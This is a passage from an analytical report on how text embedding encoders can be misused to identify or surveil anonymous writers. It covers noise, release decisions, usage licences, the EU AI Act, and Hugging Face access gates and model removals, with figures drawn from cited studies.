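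Keeping people's texts on their own devices during training is a weaker measure. Han and colleagues did this but make no formal privacy claim. They warn that the shared model updates might still contain memorised text or details that identify an author.

### Adding noise to embeddings

A company can also add random noise to embeddings before it stores or shares them. If an embedding has 768 numbers and length 1, and the noise in each number has a standard deviation of σ, the noisy version's cosine similarity to the original is about:

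1 / √(1 + 768σ² / n)

For a single post, n is 1. If someone averages n posts with roughly the same embedding, the noise partly cancels out:

| Noise (σ) | Similarity to original, one post | Average of 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

Adding fresh noise to each message can badly distort a single message but does little to hide a person who has written a hundred on the same subject, because averaging them cancels much of the noise. Real posts cover a range of subjects, but an operator could average only the posts on one subject. Fresh noise for each post therefore works best for isolated texts, such as a single message to a health chatbot.

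Noise offers no protection against someone who has both the encoder and the posts, because they can calculate clean embeddings themselves.

### When the topic identifies the writer

Suppose a woman posts anonymously about teaching the cello, volunteering on a lifeboat and caring for a deaf son. A developer could erase her gender and occupation from the embeddings, but her lifeboat work and her son's deafness could still help identify her. If the developer erased those subjects too, the encoder would be useless for finding posts about lifeboats or deafness, and most people would want it for that kind of search.

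A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues cite Sweeney's finding that postcode area, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. They also note that differential privacy was designed for structured databases and doesn't account for attacks like theirs. They mostly suggest measures for companies other than the encoder's developer. Websites could limit bulk access to users' posts, and chatbot providers could watch for attempts to identify people.

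Removing information about writing style from an encoder would do little harm to search, but general-purpose encoders such as E5 contain little of it anyway. Authorship encoders rely on that information, so removing it would make them useless.

### What researchers thought about misuse in 2022

These choices only help if developers think about misuse. The 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, run before ChatGPT's release, also asked language-technology researchers and practitioners how they dealt with misuse. The survey was advertised on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit. Only 48 of the 256 participants completed it, and almost all of those 48 were in Europe or North America.

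| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research | 77% |
| Thought about it often or always | 46% |
| Took no steps to prevent misuse of their work | 31.8% |
| Chose tasks they believed were less open to misuse | 22.7% |
| Felt positive about their institution's support | 37.5% |

With so few respondents, the first two figures would be uncertain by 12 to 14 percentage points even if the sample had been random. People who finish a survey about misuse probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the true level of concern may have been lower.

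In a survey by Kaffee and colleagues, respondents mostly considered misuse when planning a project or writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues argue that possible harms are often clearer once a model or dataset is finished. They propose a short checklist on dual use that conferences could add to their existing ethics forms.

### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

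NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires authors to say in a checklist whether they have described safeguards for the responsible release of data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reproduces the full checklist.

The examples of risky releases are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The guidelines suggest usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters, and ask authors to make a good-faith effort. They acknowledge that effective safeguards are hard to provide. A separate question on broader impacts lists surveillance among the possible harms.

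The developer of an encoder could interpret this question in more than one way. Many encoders began as pretrained language models, which suggests that the question applies, but a developer might decide that a search tool isn't high-risk and answer that it doesn't. Safety filters are also a poor fit, because an encoder outputs only a list of numbers.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs text from a language model's internal numbers for the last token, and recovers about half the tokens in 16-token passages. The researchers say they released only components trained on Wikipedia and no tools aimed at private data.

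This limits what someone can do with the files as they are, but it's a weak barrier to anyone willing to retrain them. Zhao and colleagues also published their code and instructions for rebuilding the training data, and training takes about seven hours on two data-centre GPUs. Their method worked to some extent on clinical text even without retraining.

### What authors release and withhold

Papers on identifying or imitating writers vary widely in what they release:

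| Paper | Released | Withheld | Position on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Code and multilingual authorship encoder | Neither of these | Names the danger to anonymous writers |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Code and a corpus of 778,000 academic papers | Neither of these | Considers the corpus low-risk and asks users to assess their own applications |
| Han and colleagues | Code and overall results | Author targets, private adjustments and linkable text | Calls for consent, disclosure and access controls in any deployment |
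| Lermen and colleagues | A description of the method and results | Code, processed data, exact prompts and the agent | Considers the code and data too harmful to release |

Kim and colleagues warn that their technology could remove the anonymity of people who are at risk because of who they are, or help political actors pursue individuals. They also mention its use in criminal investigations and in studying historical documents. They propose no safeguards for the encoder in their ethics section, though it is the most directly useful item in the table for linking accounts by writing style. Part of their funding came from HIATUS, the US intelligence programme on identifying authors.

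Kulumba and colleagues have a better case for openness because their corpus contains only signed academic work. They warn that this kind of technology could expose whistleblowers and politically vulnerable writers, and they acknowledge that models trained on the corpus may work on other kinds of writing. One version of their encoder did much better than guessing on fan fiction, which supports that warning. But asking users to consider the risks does not stop a user who intends harm.

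Lermen and colleagues were the most cautious. They argue that a moderately skilled person could already build such an attack, so warning the public does more good than harm. They withheld the code because it would have made the attack trivial for everyone else, and the data because it came from real people's profiles. Publishing the warning but not the code makes sense if most attackers lack the skill to build the attack themselves. Skill matters less now that AI agents can write software from a description, although withholding the exact prompts still leaves the attacker some work.

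Withholding the code and data as a precaution also makes it harder for a website that wants to protect its users to check whether a proposed defence would stop the attack.

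## Usage terms in licences and model cards

A developer can also publish an encoder in full but forbid some uses of it. The terms may be in the licence, which gives people legal permission to use the model, or in the model card.

### What each kind of term does

Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues describe the mixture of licences on Hugging Face in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (2025). Some are decades-old software licences, and others were written for machine learning. The table shows how four kinds of terms would affect someone who wanted to search other people's posts:

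| Terms | Example | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Allows it; anyone who passes the model on must keep the licence notices |
| Non-commercial licence | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Stops a company from selling it, but not a stalker from running it |
| Behavioural-use licence | OpenRAIL, Google's Gemma terms | May forbid it, whether or not anyone makes money |
| Statement of intended use | A paragraph in a model card | Advises against it at most |

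A licence has legal force because people normally need the owner's permission to copy or distribute a copyrighted work. According to Stalnaker and colleagues, someone who goes beyond what a licence allows may be infringing copyright, if copyright protects the work. Courts enforce ordinary software licences. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Italian ruling that breaching an open-source licence cancelled it retroactively, which made selling the software an infringement.

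It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, because an automated process produces them. If copyright doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms. Someone who clicked "accept" before downloading the model probably agreed, but someone who got the files from a friend may not have.

Even a valid licence gives little protection to the person under surveillance. A woman whose stalker broke an encoder's terms generally couldn't sue him under the licence, because the agreement is between him and the developer. The developer could sue, but only if it found out about the stalking and was willing to pay for a lawsuit. A foreign security service would have little reason to worry about being sued.

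A statement of intended use normally has no legal force of its own, although a licence can make following it a condition. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues note in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) that model cards have no explicit enforcement mechanism.

### Clauses on harassment, personal data and surveillance

Behavioural-use licences are also called responsible AI licences, or RAILs. One of the best known comes from BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM. It forbids people to use the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the terms for Meta's Llama models, which also forbid users to "facilitate" harassment. That word could matter for encoders, because someone who uses one to search a forum and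 hands a list of names to an angry crowd may not have harassed anyone personally, but has made it easier for others to do so.

McDuff and colleagues also run an online tool that helps developers write such licences. It has ten mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to create 308 licences:

| What the clause forbids | Share of licences |
|---|---|
| Inferring more personal information about someone without their informed consent | 100% (mandatory) |
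| Use in law enforcement, justice, immigration or asylum processes | 100% (mandatory) |
| Defaming, disparaging, harassing or exploiting others | 24% |
| Harassment, abuse, threats or bullying | 21% |
| Sharing personal details that someone could use to harm a person or invade their privacy | 20% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |

The inference clause is the closest match to what encoders can do. It would cover a classifier that guesses people's religion from their posts, and probably a search that links a pseudonym to a real name. But none of the 25 clauses forbids surveillance in general. The bus company in the earlier example could search a forum for drivers planning to strike and argue that it had inferred nothing, because the drivers had stated their plans openly.

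Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", and the *Gemma Terms of Use* make the policy part of the agreement. However, the phrase appears in a list of harmful content that users must not generate, and an encoder generates only numbers, so the ban may not cover it. Google could argue that it does, because another part of the policy counts "outputs or results" as content, which might include embeddings.

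### Terms on widely used encoders

Most well-known open encoders have permissive licences. The table gives the licence under which each developer released its model:

| Encoder | Licence | Uses the licence forbids |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| BGE-Large | MIT | None |
| Multilingual E5 | MIT | None |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 | Apache 2.0 | None |
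| jina-embeddings-v3 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Commercial use |
| EmbeddingGemma | Gemma terms | Harassment, tracking people without consent and others |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| LUAR (authorship encoder) | Apache 2.0 | None |

Of the encoders in the table, only the first version of EmbeddingGemma has terms against surveillance or harassment. LUAR, the one best suited to linking accounts by writing style, has none. A permissive licence doesn't make stalking legal, but it gives the developer no grounds to object when someone uses the encoder for it.

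The most popular encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is also one of the least restricted. In mid-2026, the security company Endor Labs' copy of the model's details, *sentence-transformers all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, listed about 243 million downloads and no access gate. The model card describes its intended use as encoding sentences and short paragraphs.

Google made people log in and accept its terms before downloading the first EmbeddingGemma, although it processed their requests immediately. By August 2026, Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* showed 2.6 million downloads in the previous month. The card acknowledges that people could misuse embeddings but doesn't describe how. It says technical limitations and user education can help, and refers readers to the prohibited use policy. Its paragraph on privacy is mainly about personal information in the training data, not about the people whose posts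 a user might search.

Google dropped the restrictions in 2026, when it released the Gemma 4 family under Apache 2.0. *Gemma 4* (2026), the company's announcement, describes open technology as good for Google, its users and the world. Vera and colleagues announced EmbeddingGemma 2 on 6 October, also under Apache 2.0. The old terms still apply to the first EmbeddingGemma, but anyone who dislikes them can use the new model instead.

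Google is stricter about models that it runs itself. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which applies to customers of the paid Gemini API, forbids content that tracks or monitors people without their consent. Someone barred from tracking people with Gemini Embedding 2 can still download EmbeddingGemma 2, a partial imitation of that model with no such rule.

The policy may also be hard to enforce against customers who only want embeddings. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, automated systems scan API use for violations such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. These systems would probably miss someone who embeds a neighbour's harmless posts about gardening and school runs.

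Cohere's *Representation Benchmarks*, the documentation for its hosted encoders, gives the clearest warning about encoders. Its list of malicious uses includes using embeddings to classify the "group identity or demographics of text authors". It says that people should provide such information by consent, and that no automatic system should infer it. The list also includes classifiers that a company deliberately makes hard to explain, and automated decisions that affect people without human involvement.

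Cohere says that all the misuses it lists break its terms of use, and it reserves the right to restrict access at any time. A developer that releases its model openly could publish the same list, but it couldn't threaten to restrict access because it has no customer accounts to close. Cohere's list covers sorting writers into groups but doesn't mention naming an individual or linking two accounts, which is an important kind of misuse.

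### How common behavioural-use licences are

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues estimate that about 40,000 software and model repositories had one by the end of 2023. The table combines their counts for models on Hugging Face with the later analysis in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*:

| Date | Models with responsible AI licences | Share of licensed models |
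|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

The 2025 analysis covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It found these licences on 12.1% of the licensed models, which works out at about 79,000. The number of models with these licences had nearly doubled since January 2024, while their share had halved. The size of that fall is uncertain because the two analyses may not have grouped the licences in exactly the same way. Open-source licences such as MIT and Apache accounted for 61.5%.

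Much of the early growth in behavioural-use licences came from text-to-image models rather than encoders. These models were the most common type with such licences in January 2024, because Stable Diffusion had one and many people adapted it. Models under behavioural-use licences ranked fourth by downloads, behind those under Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

The most recent count, from May 2026, is *License Distribution on Hugging Face* by the technology analyst firm RedMonk. It covers about 2.9 million models and found that almost 70% had no licence. Among the rest, Apache was about two and a half times as common as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family came third. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open source.

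When a model is released without a licence, the owner keeps all rights by default. Someone who downloads it may therefore have less legal permission than someone who downloads a model whose licence forbids surveillance. In practice, people often treat a missing licence as permission for any use.

### What happens to the terms when people reuse a model

Few people who use an encoder download the original and read its licence. Others may use a version that someone else has fine-tuned, or an application with the model built in. A behavioural-use clause reaches them only if each developer along the way passes it on.

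Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of Hugging Face models in which one model was derived from the other. The licence changed in 15% of pairs, usually to a more permissive one. The Gemma terms were most often replaced by an Apache or MIT licence, although they require anyone who shares a derived model to include a copy of the agreement.

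The 15% covers all licences, including permissive ones that developers have little reason to change. The rate for restrictive licences alone could be higher.

Developers drop far more usage terms when they build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, linked popular models to about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By their rules, 35.5% of these links broke the model's licence. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with a machine-learning licence kept that kind of licence. In 85% of the breaches, a developer had put a model with a machine-learning licence in a project with a permissive one.

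The 35.5% figure depends on how strictly the researchers interpreted the licences. A compatibility tool from the European Commission would have flagged only 3.2% of the same links, because it doesn't cover the special terms in machine-learning licences.

*Don't Trust the Label*, a 2026 study by Jewitt and colleagues, followed 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model and then to an application. Machine-learning licences survived the step from model to application in 4.2% of cases. That is ten times the rate in their earlier study, probably because the later one included only models that declare their training data, but it is still very low. For example, of 321 applications that had a known licence and used StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, 314 had dropped the model's licence category.

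Licence terms also get lost between the training data and the finished encoder. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 declared training datasets. Nine of them have no licence, and three require anyone who builds on them to keep the same terms. The encoder's Apache label reflects none of this, and 1,656 applications in the study used the encoder.

Developers often leave out even the simplest licence terms, so leaving out behavioural-use clauses may not mean they object to them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt (2026) found that 95.8% of the models audited lacked the licence text that their permissive labels require, and that only 5.75% of applications preserved a model's notices properly. Keeping a notice takes almost no effort, so carelessness explains these omissions better than disagreement does.

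Most of these studies are limited because they compare licence labels, and a wrong label doesn't cancel the original terms. Many applications don't contain the model but download it from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. Someone who uses a mislabelled application for surveillance could therefore be breaking a rule they had no practical way of knowing about. None of the studies reports separate figures for encoders, but developers have no obvious reason to treat encoder licences more carefully.

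### Arguments for and against behavioural-use clauses

Developers who choose these clauses often want a compromise between publishing a model without conditions and not publishing it at all. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers and developers who had used them, and a common theme was that they wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. A small laboratory may not have the legal expertise to write a custom agreement, so a ready-made licence gives it an option that large companies already had.

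Supporters also argue that licences can fill gaps in the law. Legislators move slowly and have to write general rules, while a developer can forbid a use that is dangerous with a particular model. A clause can have effects outside court. Hugging Face staff cited a project's licence when explaining a model's removal, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). A recruitment company with lawyers and a reputation to protect might follow a ban on inferring applicants' religion even if nobody was likely to check.

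Open-source advocates object to usage restrictions on principle. Free software gives people four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and share modified versions. A ban on surveillance contradicts the first, however good the reason for it. Anyone who accepts one exception also has to decide who makes the next. For example, a developer could forbid journalists from using an encoder to search leaked documents and say this protects people's privacy.

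Terms can also change after people start to depend on a model. Gabriel Toscano, a graduate student in public policy, made this point in a talk published in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025). Some licences link to a separate acceptable use policy, which the developer can rewrite. Google reserves the right to update its Gemma policy from time to time.

Much of the burden of usage terms falls on people who try to obey them, since a stalker doesn't consult a lawyer before using a model. According to VentureBeat's *Google releases Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0*, the old Gemma licence pushed many companies towards models from Mistral or Alibaba, because their lawyers had to review its terms and work out how they applied to unusual cases.

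Broad clauses can also forbid useful work. Read literally, the ban on inferring personal information without consent might stop a researcher from testing whether an encoder reveals people's health. It might also stop a website from working out that one person runs 50 fake accounts, because that person is unlikely to consent. Developers could write exceptions for research and security, but each exception makes the licence longer and gives surveillance companies a pretext for using the encoder.

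The practical objection is that nobody can see most violations. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, say that tools for tracking compliance are severely lacking. Software can scan a project's code to detect that it uses a certain model, but not what the project's users do with it. Developers of text and image generators may eventually be able to trace misuse through hidden marks in the output, but this would help less with encoders, because someone searching through other people's posts has no reason to publish the embeddings.

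Several developers have changed their minds about behavioural-use clauses. Stable Diffusion's licence changed from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers are struggling with the uncertainty these clauses bring, since courts haven't tested them.

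A behavioural-use clause on a general-purpose encoder probably prevents very little misuse, because people can ignore it or download an equally good model without one. The case for a clause is stronger for authorship encoders, because there are fewer alternatives and some likely users, such as companies that sell investigation software, have reason to avoid a lawsuit. However, a clause on a new model wouldn't affect people who already have the authorship encoder LUAR.

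Jewitt and colleagues recommend that developers who need users to comply with their terms should combine a restrictive licence with a contract or controlled access. A signed agreement would at least identify the user and make it easier to prove that they accepted the terms.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines these models as ones that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. People use encoders for search, classification and grouping, so one could argue that encoders qualify.

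Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a text encoder is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model. Under their main test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A text encoder does not generate language, images or video. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide differently about an unusual model.

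Small encoders would also fall below the computing threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the first EmbeddingGemma has about 300 million parameters and trained on about 320 billion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10⁸) × (3.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁰

That figure is less than a hundredth of the threshold, though it excludes the training of the earlier model from which Google built the encoder. An encoder with several billion parameters, adapted from a chatbot's model, could exceed the threshold if the training of the chatbot's model is counted. It would still not meet the test's other condition, because it generates no text.

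Use restrictions can disqualify a provider from the Act's open-source exemption, which removes most of the documentation duties. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. A licence that bans commercial use does not qualify. A ban on surveillance may be allowed, because the guidelines seem to permit narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights.

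Most encoder developers don't need the exemption because the duties don't apply to them. The exemption could still influence the terms on encoders if a company chooses a permissive licence so that its chatbot models qualify, then uses the same licence for its encoders.

The EU AI Act also regulates some uses of AI, whatever model is involved. For example, an employer's system for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour can count as high-risk even if its encoder has an Apache licence and is exempt from the rules on general-purpose models. The resulting duties fall on the system's provider and the employer, so the law can restrict the use even if the encoder's developer doesn't forbid it.

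## Access gates and removals on model-sharing sites

A developer can release an encoder and keep some control over who downloads it by putting it behind an access gate on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face can also remove models that break its rules.

### How a gate works

Models on Hugging Face have no gate unless the publisher adds one. The site's documentation, Hugging Face's *Gated models*, describes how people get access to a gated model:

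1. Request: the user logs in, opens the model's page and agrees to share their username and email address with the publisher. The publisher can add questions about the user's employer, country or plans, and boxes to tick, such as a promise not to use the model commercially.
2. Approval: under automatic approval, which is the default, the user gets access immediately. Under manual approval, the publisher accepts or rejects each request, and people it rejects can't apply again.
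3. Download: the user downloads the files in a browser, or with a script that uses their login details.
4. Review: the publisher can see who applied, with each person's name, username, email address, time of request and current status. It can withdraw anyone's access at any time without notice.

Each approval covers one person, so a company with ten engineers may need ten approvals. According to a more recent copy of the documentation, Hugging Face also lets publishers reset a request, which removes the person's access until they agree to the terms and apply again. Some publishers screen people elsewhere first. For example, when Meta released its Llama 2 language models, people had to apply on Meta's own website.

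Once someone has downloaded a gated encoder, the publisher has no more control over that copy than it would if the model were ungated. If the publisher learns that an approved user is a stalker, it can block that person from downloading the encoder again but can't stop them from using the copy they have.

### What a gate can do

| | Automatic approval | Manual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Deters misuse | Slightly, because users have to leave contact details | Somewhat more, because users have to wait and may have to explain their plans |
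| Records who has access | Yes | Yes |
| Screens users before they download | Hardly | Yes, but mostly from what they write about themselves |
| Shows how people use the model | No | No |
| Recalls copies | No | No |

A gate probably deters people who act on impulse more than those with a plan, because anyone can create an account with a new email address in a few minutes. The automatic gate on the first EmbeddingGemma didn't keep it from becoming popular.

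An access gate's record of approved users could help an investigation only if investigators already suspect that someone used a particular encoder. A list of 200 users might then help them identify a suspect, but a list of 100,000 would be of little use without other evidence.

Manual approval lets the publisher turn people away, but a stalker can claim to be a researcher, and the publisher may reject a real researcher. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, an applicant from the Harbin Institute of Technology asks Meta to reconsider rejecting their request for an image model, which they wanted for non-commercial research on robots. The post doesn't give Meta's reason. Manual approval also takes a lot of work, since reviewing 10,000 requests at three minutes each would take 500 hours.

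Gates are harder to overlook than licences because people have to get past a gate before they can use the model, although many may accept the terms without reading them. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of what Hugging Face users discuss, counted 85 mentions of access permission and only five of licensing.

A gate also reduces the privacy of people who use the model. A whistleblower who wants to test her own anonymity with a gated authorship encoder has to give her contact details to its publisher, which may be a company or government laboratory she has reason to distrust.

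### How common gates are

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) is a study of Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers took the 200 most downloaded models in each week, which gave them 2,875 models and about half of all downloads, and had annotators record whether each model had a gate. The table shows gated models' share of those downloads:

| Type of gate | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
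|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept conditions | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Accept conditions and share information | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Total | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

*Economies of Open Intelligence* describes gating as rising, which is true over the whole period, although the total fell between 2024 and 2025.

These figures can't show whether gates reduce downloads. A gate may deter people, but publishers may also be more likely to gate large models that few people can run. Comparing downloads of the same model before and after its publisher added a gate would give better evidence.

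The study does not give separate gating figures for encoders. But models that embed or classify text accounted for 75.2% of downloads up to 2022, when gated models' share rounded to zero, so the encoders that were popular then must have spread almost entirely without gates.

Gates are more common in some specialised fields. Of the 45 open medical models in *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), 22 had a gate. Prov-GigaPath, for example, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its access form limits people to research use. The developer of an encoder could also use an Apache licence and require people to promise on an access form not to track anyone. But the Apache licence lets users pass the files on, and people who get them that way don't see the form.

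### Ungated copies

A single approved user can get around a gate by uploading the model again without one. People have many ordinary reasons to upload copies, such as sharing a version converted to run on a phone or shrunk to fit on a laptop.

In the last year covered by *Economies of Open Intelligence*, three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads of new models. The ten most downloaded new models included a repackaged version of Llama 3.2 but none of Meta's own Llama uploads, which are generally gated. People may have chosen the repackaged version for convenience. The study doesn't report how many such copies lack a gate.

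Some users look for copies because of the gate. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone waiting for access to several Llama models is advised to find an ungated copy. A reply in another thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, gives similar advice and explains that Hugging Face generally leaves manual approvals to the publisher.

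### Rules on harassment and privacy

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no changes to it by October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*).

ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes two clauses relevant to doxxing. One restricts "Content involving harassment, bullying, or demeaning behavior". The other restricts content that violates a third party's privacy, including "publishing others' private information, such as a physical or email address" without explicit permission.

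Neither clause mentions surveillance or linking accounts, and both mainly cover what the upload contains. A spreadsheet of activists' home addresses would clearly break the privacy rule, but an ordinary encoder wouldn't, even if someone could use it to find the post in which an activist reveals where she lives.

Hugging Face's policy requires people to take steps, before uploading anything, to reduce the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face could add a similar duty for tools that identify people, but it would be hard to apply to encoders, because the features that help identify people also make encoders useful for search.

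ConductAtlas also reports that the policy lets Hugging Face extend moderation to other kinds of content as machine learning advances. The company could therefore probably remove an encoder built for stalking without rewriting its rules.

The policy's stated principles are broader than these clauses. In 2023, Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasised consent, including consent to how people's identities and expressions are represented. Someone who uses an authorship encoder to link a writer's accounts rarely has that writer's consent. If the company applied the principle to everything people could do with a model, it would have grounds to restrict LUAR, but a restriction would also affect people who use LUAR to detect plagiarism.

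### Who reports violations and who decides

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can report a model or dataset and describe the problem as ethical, legal or something else. According to the company's *Moderation* page, this opens a public discussion, whereas reports about comments go to the moderation team. A public discussion could make things worse for a doxxing victim by drawing attention to the material she wants removed. The company also accepts reports by email.

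Hugging Face decides what to remove and can suspend or close accounts. A user who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body. The company says in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it weighs competing considerations in each context. This allows it to treat a research model differently from a harassment tool, but makes its decisions hard to predict.

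GitHub has a more specific rule on AI tools for creating child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda and sexually explicit media of people without their consent. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy says that the company considers a project's context, including its settings, documentation, marketing, outside links and the support its maintainers provide.

The three categories don't include surveillance or doxxing, but the same approach of examining the context around a model would suit encoders. Two projects might contain the same authorship encoder, one with instructions for checking student essays and the other with an advert offering to unmask former partners. A moderator who examined only the model files couldn't tell them apart. The approach fails when there is no context, and Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of models on Hugging Face had no model card.

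### GPT-4chan and the Bluesky posts

One of Hugging Face's best-known removals was of GPT-4chan, a text-generating language model trained on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racism and other abuse. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released it in June 2022, after using it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board. Hugging Face initially left the model up with its online demo disabled, then blocked downloads within days. People who had already downloaded it could still use and share it.

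The bots' posts were public, and Kilcher described the experiment in a video, so Hugging Face knew what the model could do and how he had used it. Hugging Face would rarely have such evidence about an encoder.

A case from November 2024 is closer to the risks of text encoders. A Hugging Face employee published a dataset of one million public posts from the social network Bluesky, with identifiers for the accounts that wrote them. The dataset was meant for machine learning research, but many users objected that nobody had asked for their consent. The employee removed it within about a day and apologised. Other people then uploaded larger collections of Bluesky posts.

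Such a dataset would save an operator the work of collecting posts. Users could also recognise their own posts in it and complain, which they couldn't do with an encoder. But the uploader took the dataset down voluntarily, so the case doesn't show how Hugging Face would deal with someone who refused.

Hugging Face's decisions have not always been consistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the site removed several models that could imitate the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president. A co-founder who removed one of the models said it violated another piece of software's ban on political uses, and that Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent.

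### Image models of real people

Most of the recent evidence on removals comes from image models used to make sexual pictures of real people. In May 2025, Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to new laws and pressure from payment processors.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models, and its users organised to save copies. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that over 5,000 of them had reappeared on Hugging Face. Many had names such as "Test model", so searching for the real person's name would not find them. A separate website matched the original names to the new copies.

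About a tenth of the deleted models turned up on Hugging Face within roughly two months. The ban may have made many of the others harder to find, although some were probably on other sites or in private collections.

In July 2025, the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models of celebrities, as it describes in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company removed some of the models but not all, and had not banned the main uploaders by 24 July.

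Transformer found similar tools on the site in June 2026, including more than a dozen from one user that targeted politicians and other public figures. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that most of the previous year's uploaders still seemed to have accounts, although the company had removed some or all of their content. Reporting had some effect, but people still uploaded new tools.

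For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), Bouchaud and Semenzin of the research group AI Forensics investigated Hugging Face Spaces, which are demos that run in a web browser. In June 2026, they used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking their output for harmful content, and none checked what users submitted.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but produced no images. Over a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Most of the sexual requests aimed to undress or sexualise the person in a photograph. Recognisable figures accounted for only 3.6% of all requests, so coverage of celebrities is a poor guide to who is at risk.

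The findings led Senator Margaret Wood Hassan to write to Hugging Face on 30 July. In the letter, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asks how the company reviews tools before they go online and how many it has removed. She also asks about the company's reported position that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform is not technically possible. The platform would have nothing to filter if someone ran an encoder on their own computer.

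### How removed models survive

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, September 2026) identified 23,947 image models that their publishers advertised for uses that at least one major hosting site restricts, including sexual images, violence and copyright infringement. Hugging Face hosted 621 of them and ModelScope, a Chinese site, hosted 20.

The sites themselves had copied about 41% of the models or their pages from elsewhere. One site, CivArchive, publishes no content policy and lists models that are stored on other sites. It listed 8,318 of the harmful models, and 997 of those were still available after Civitai removed them.

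Much of CivArchive's storage is on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, the folders where users store their uploads. About 80% of the repositories had an empty model card or none, so people have little reason to report them. Two repositories contained the same 9,982 files.

Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share hashes of the models they remove. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and identical files have identical hashes. If Civitai shared the hash of a model it had banned, Hugging Face could find exact copies even if they had been renamed. But changing a single number in the file gives it a different hash, so a list of banned encoders' hashes would miss fine-tuned and compressed versions, which people also make for legitimate reasons.

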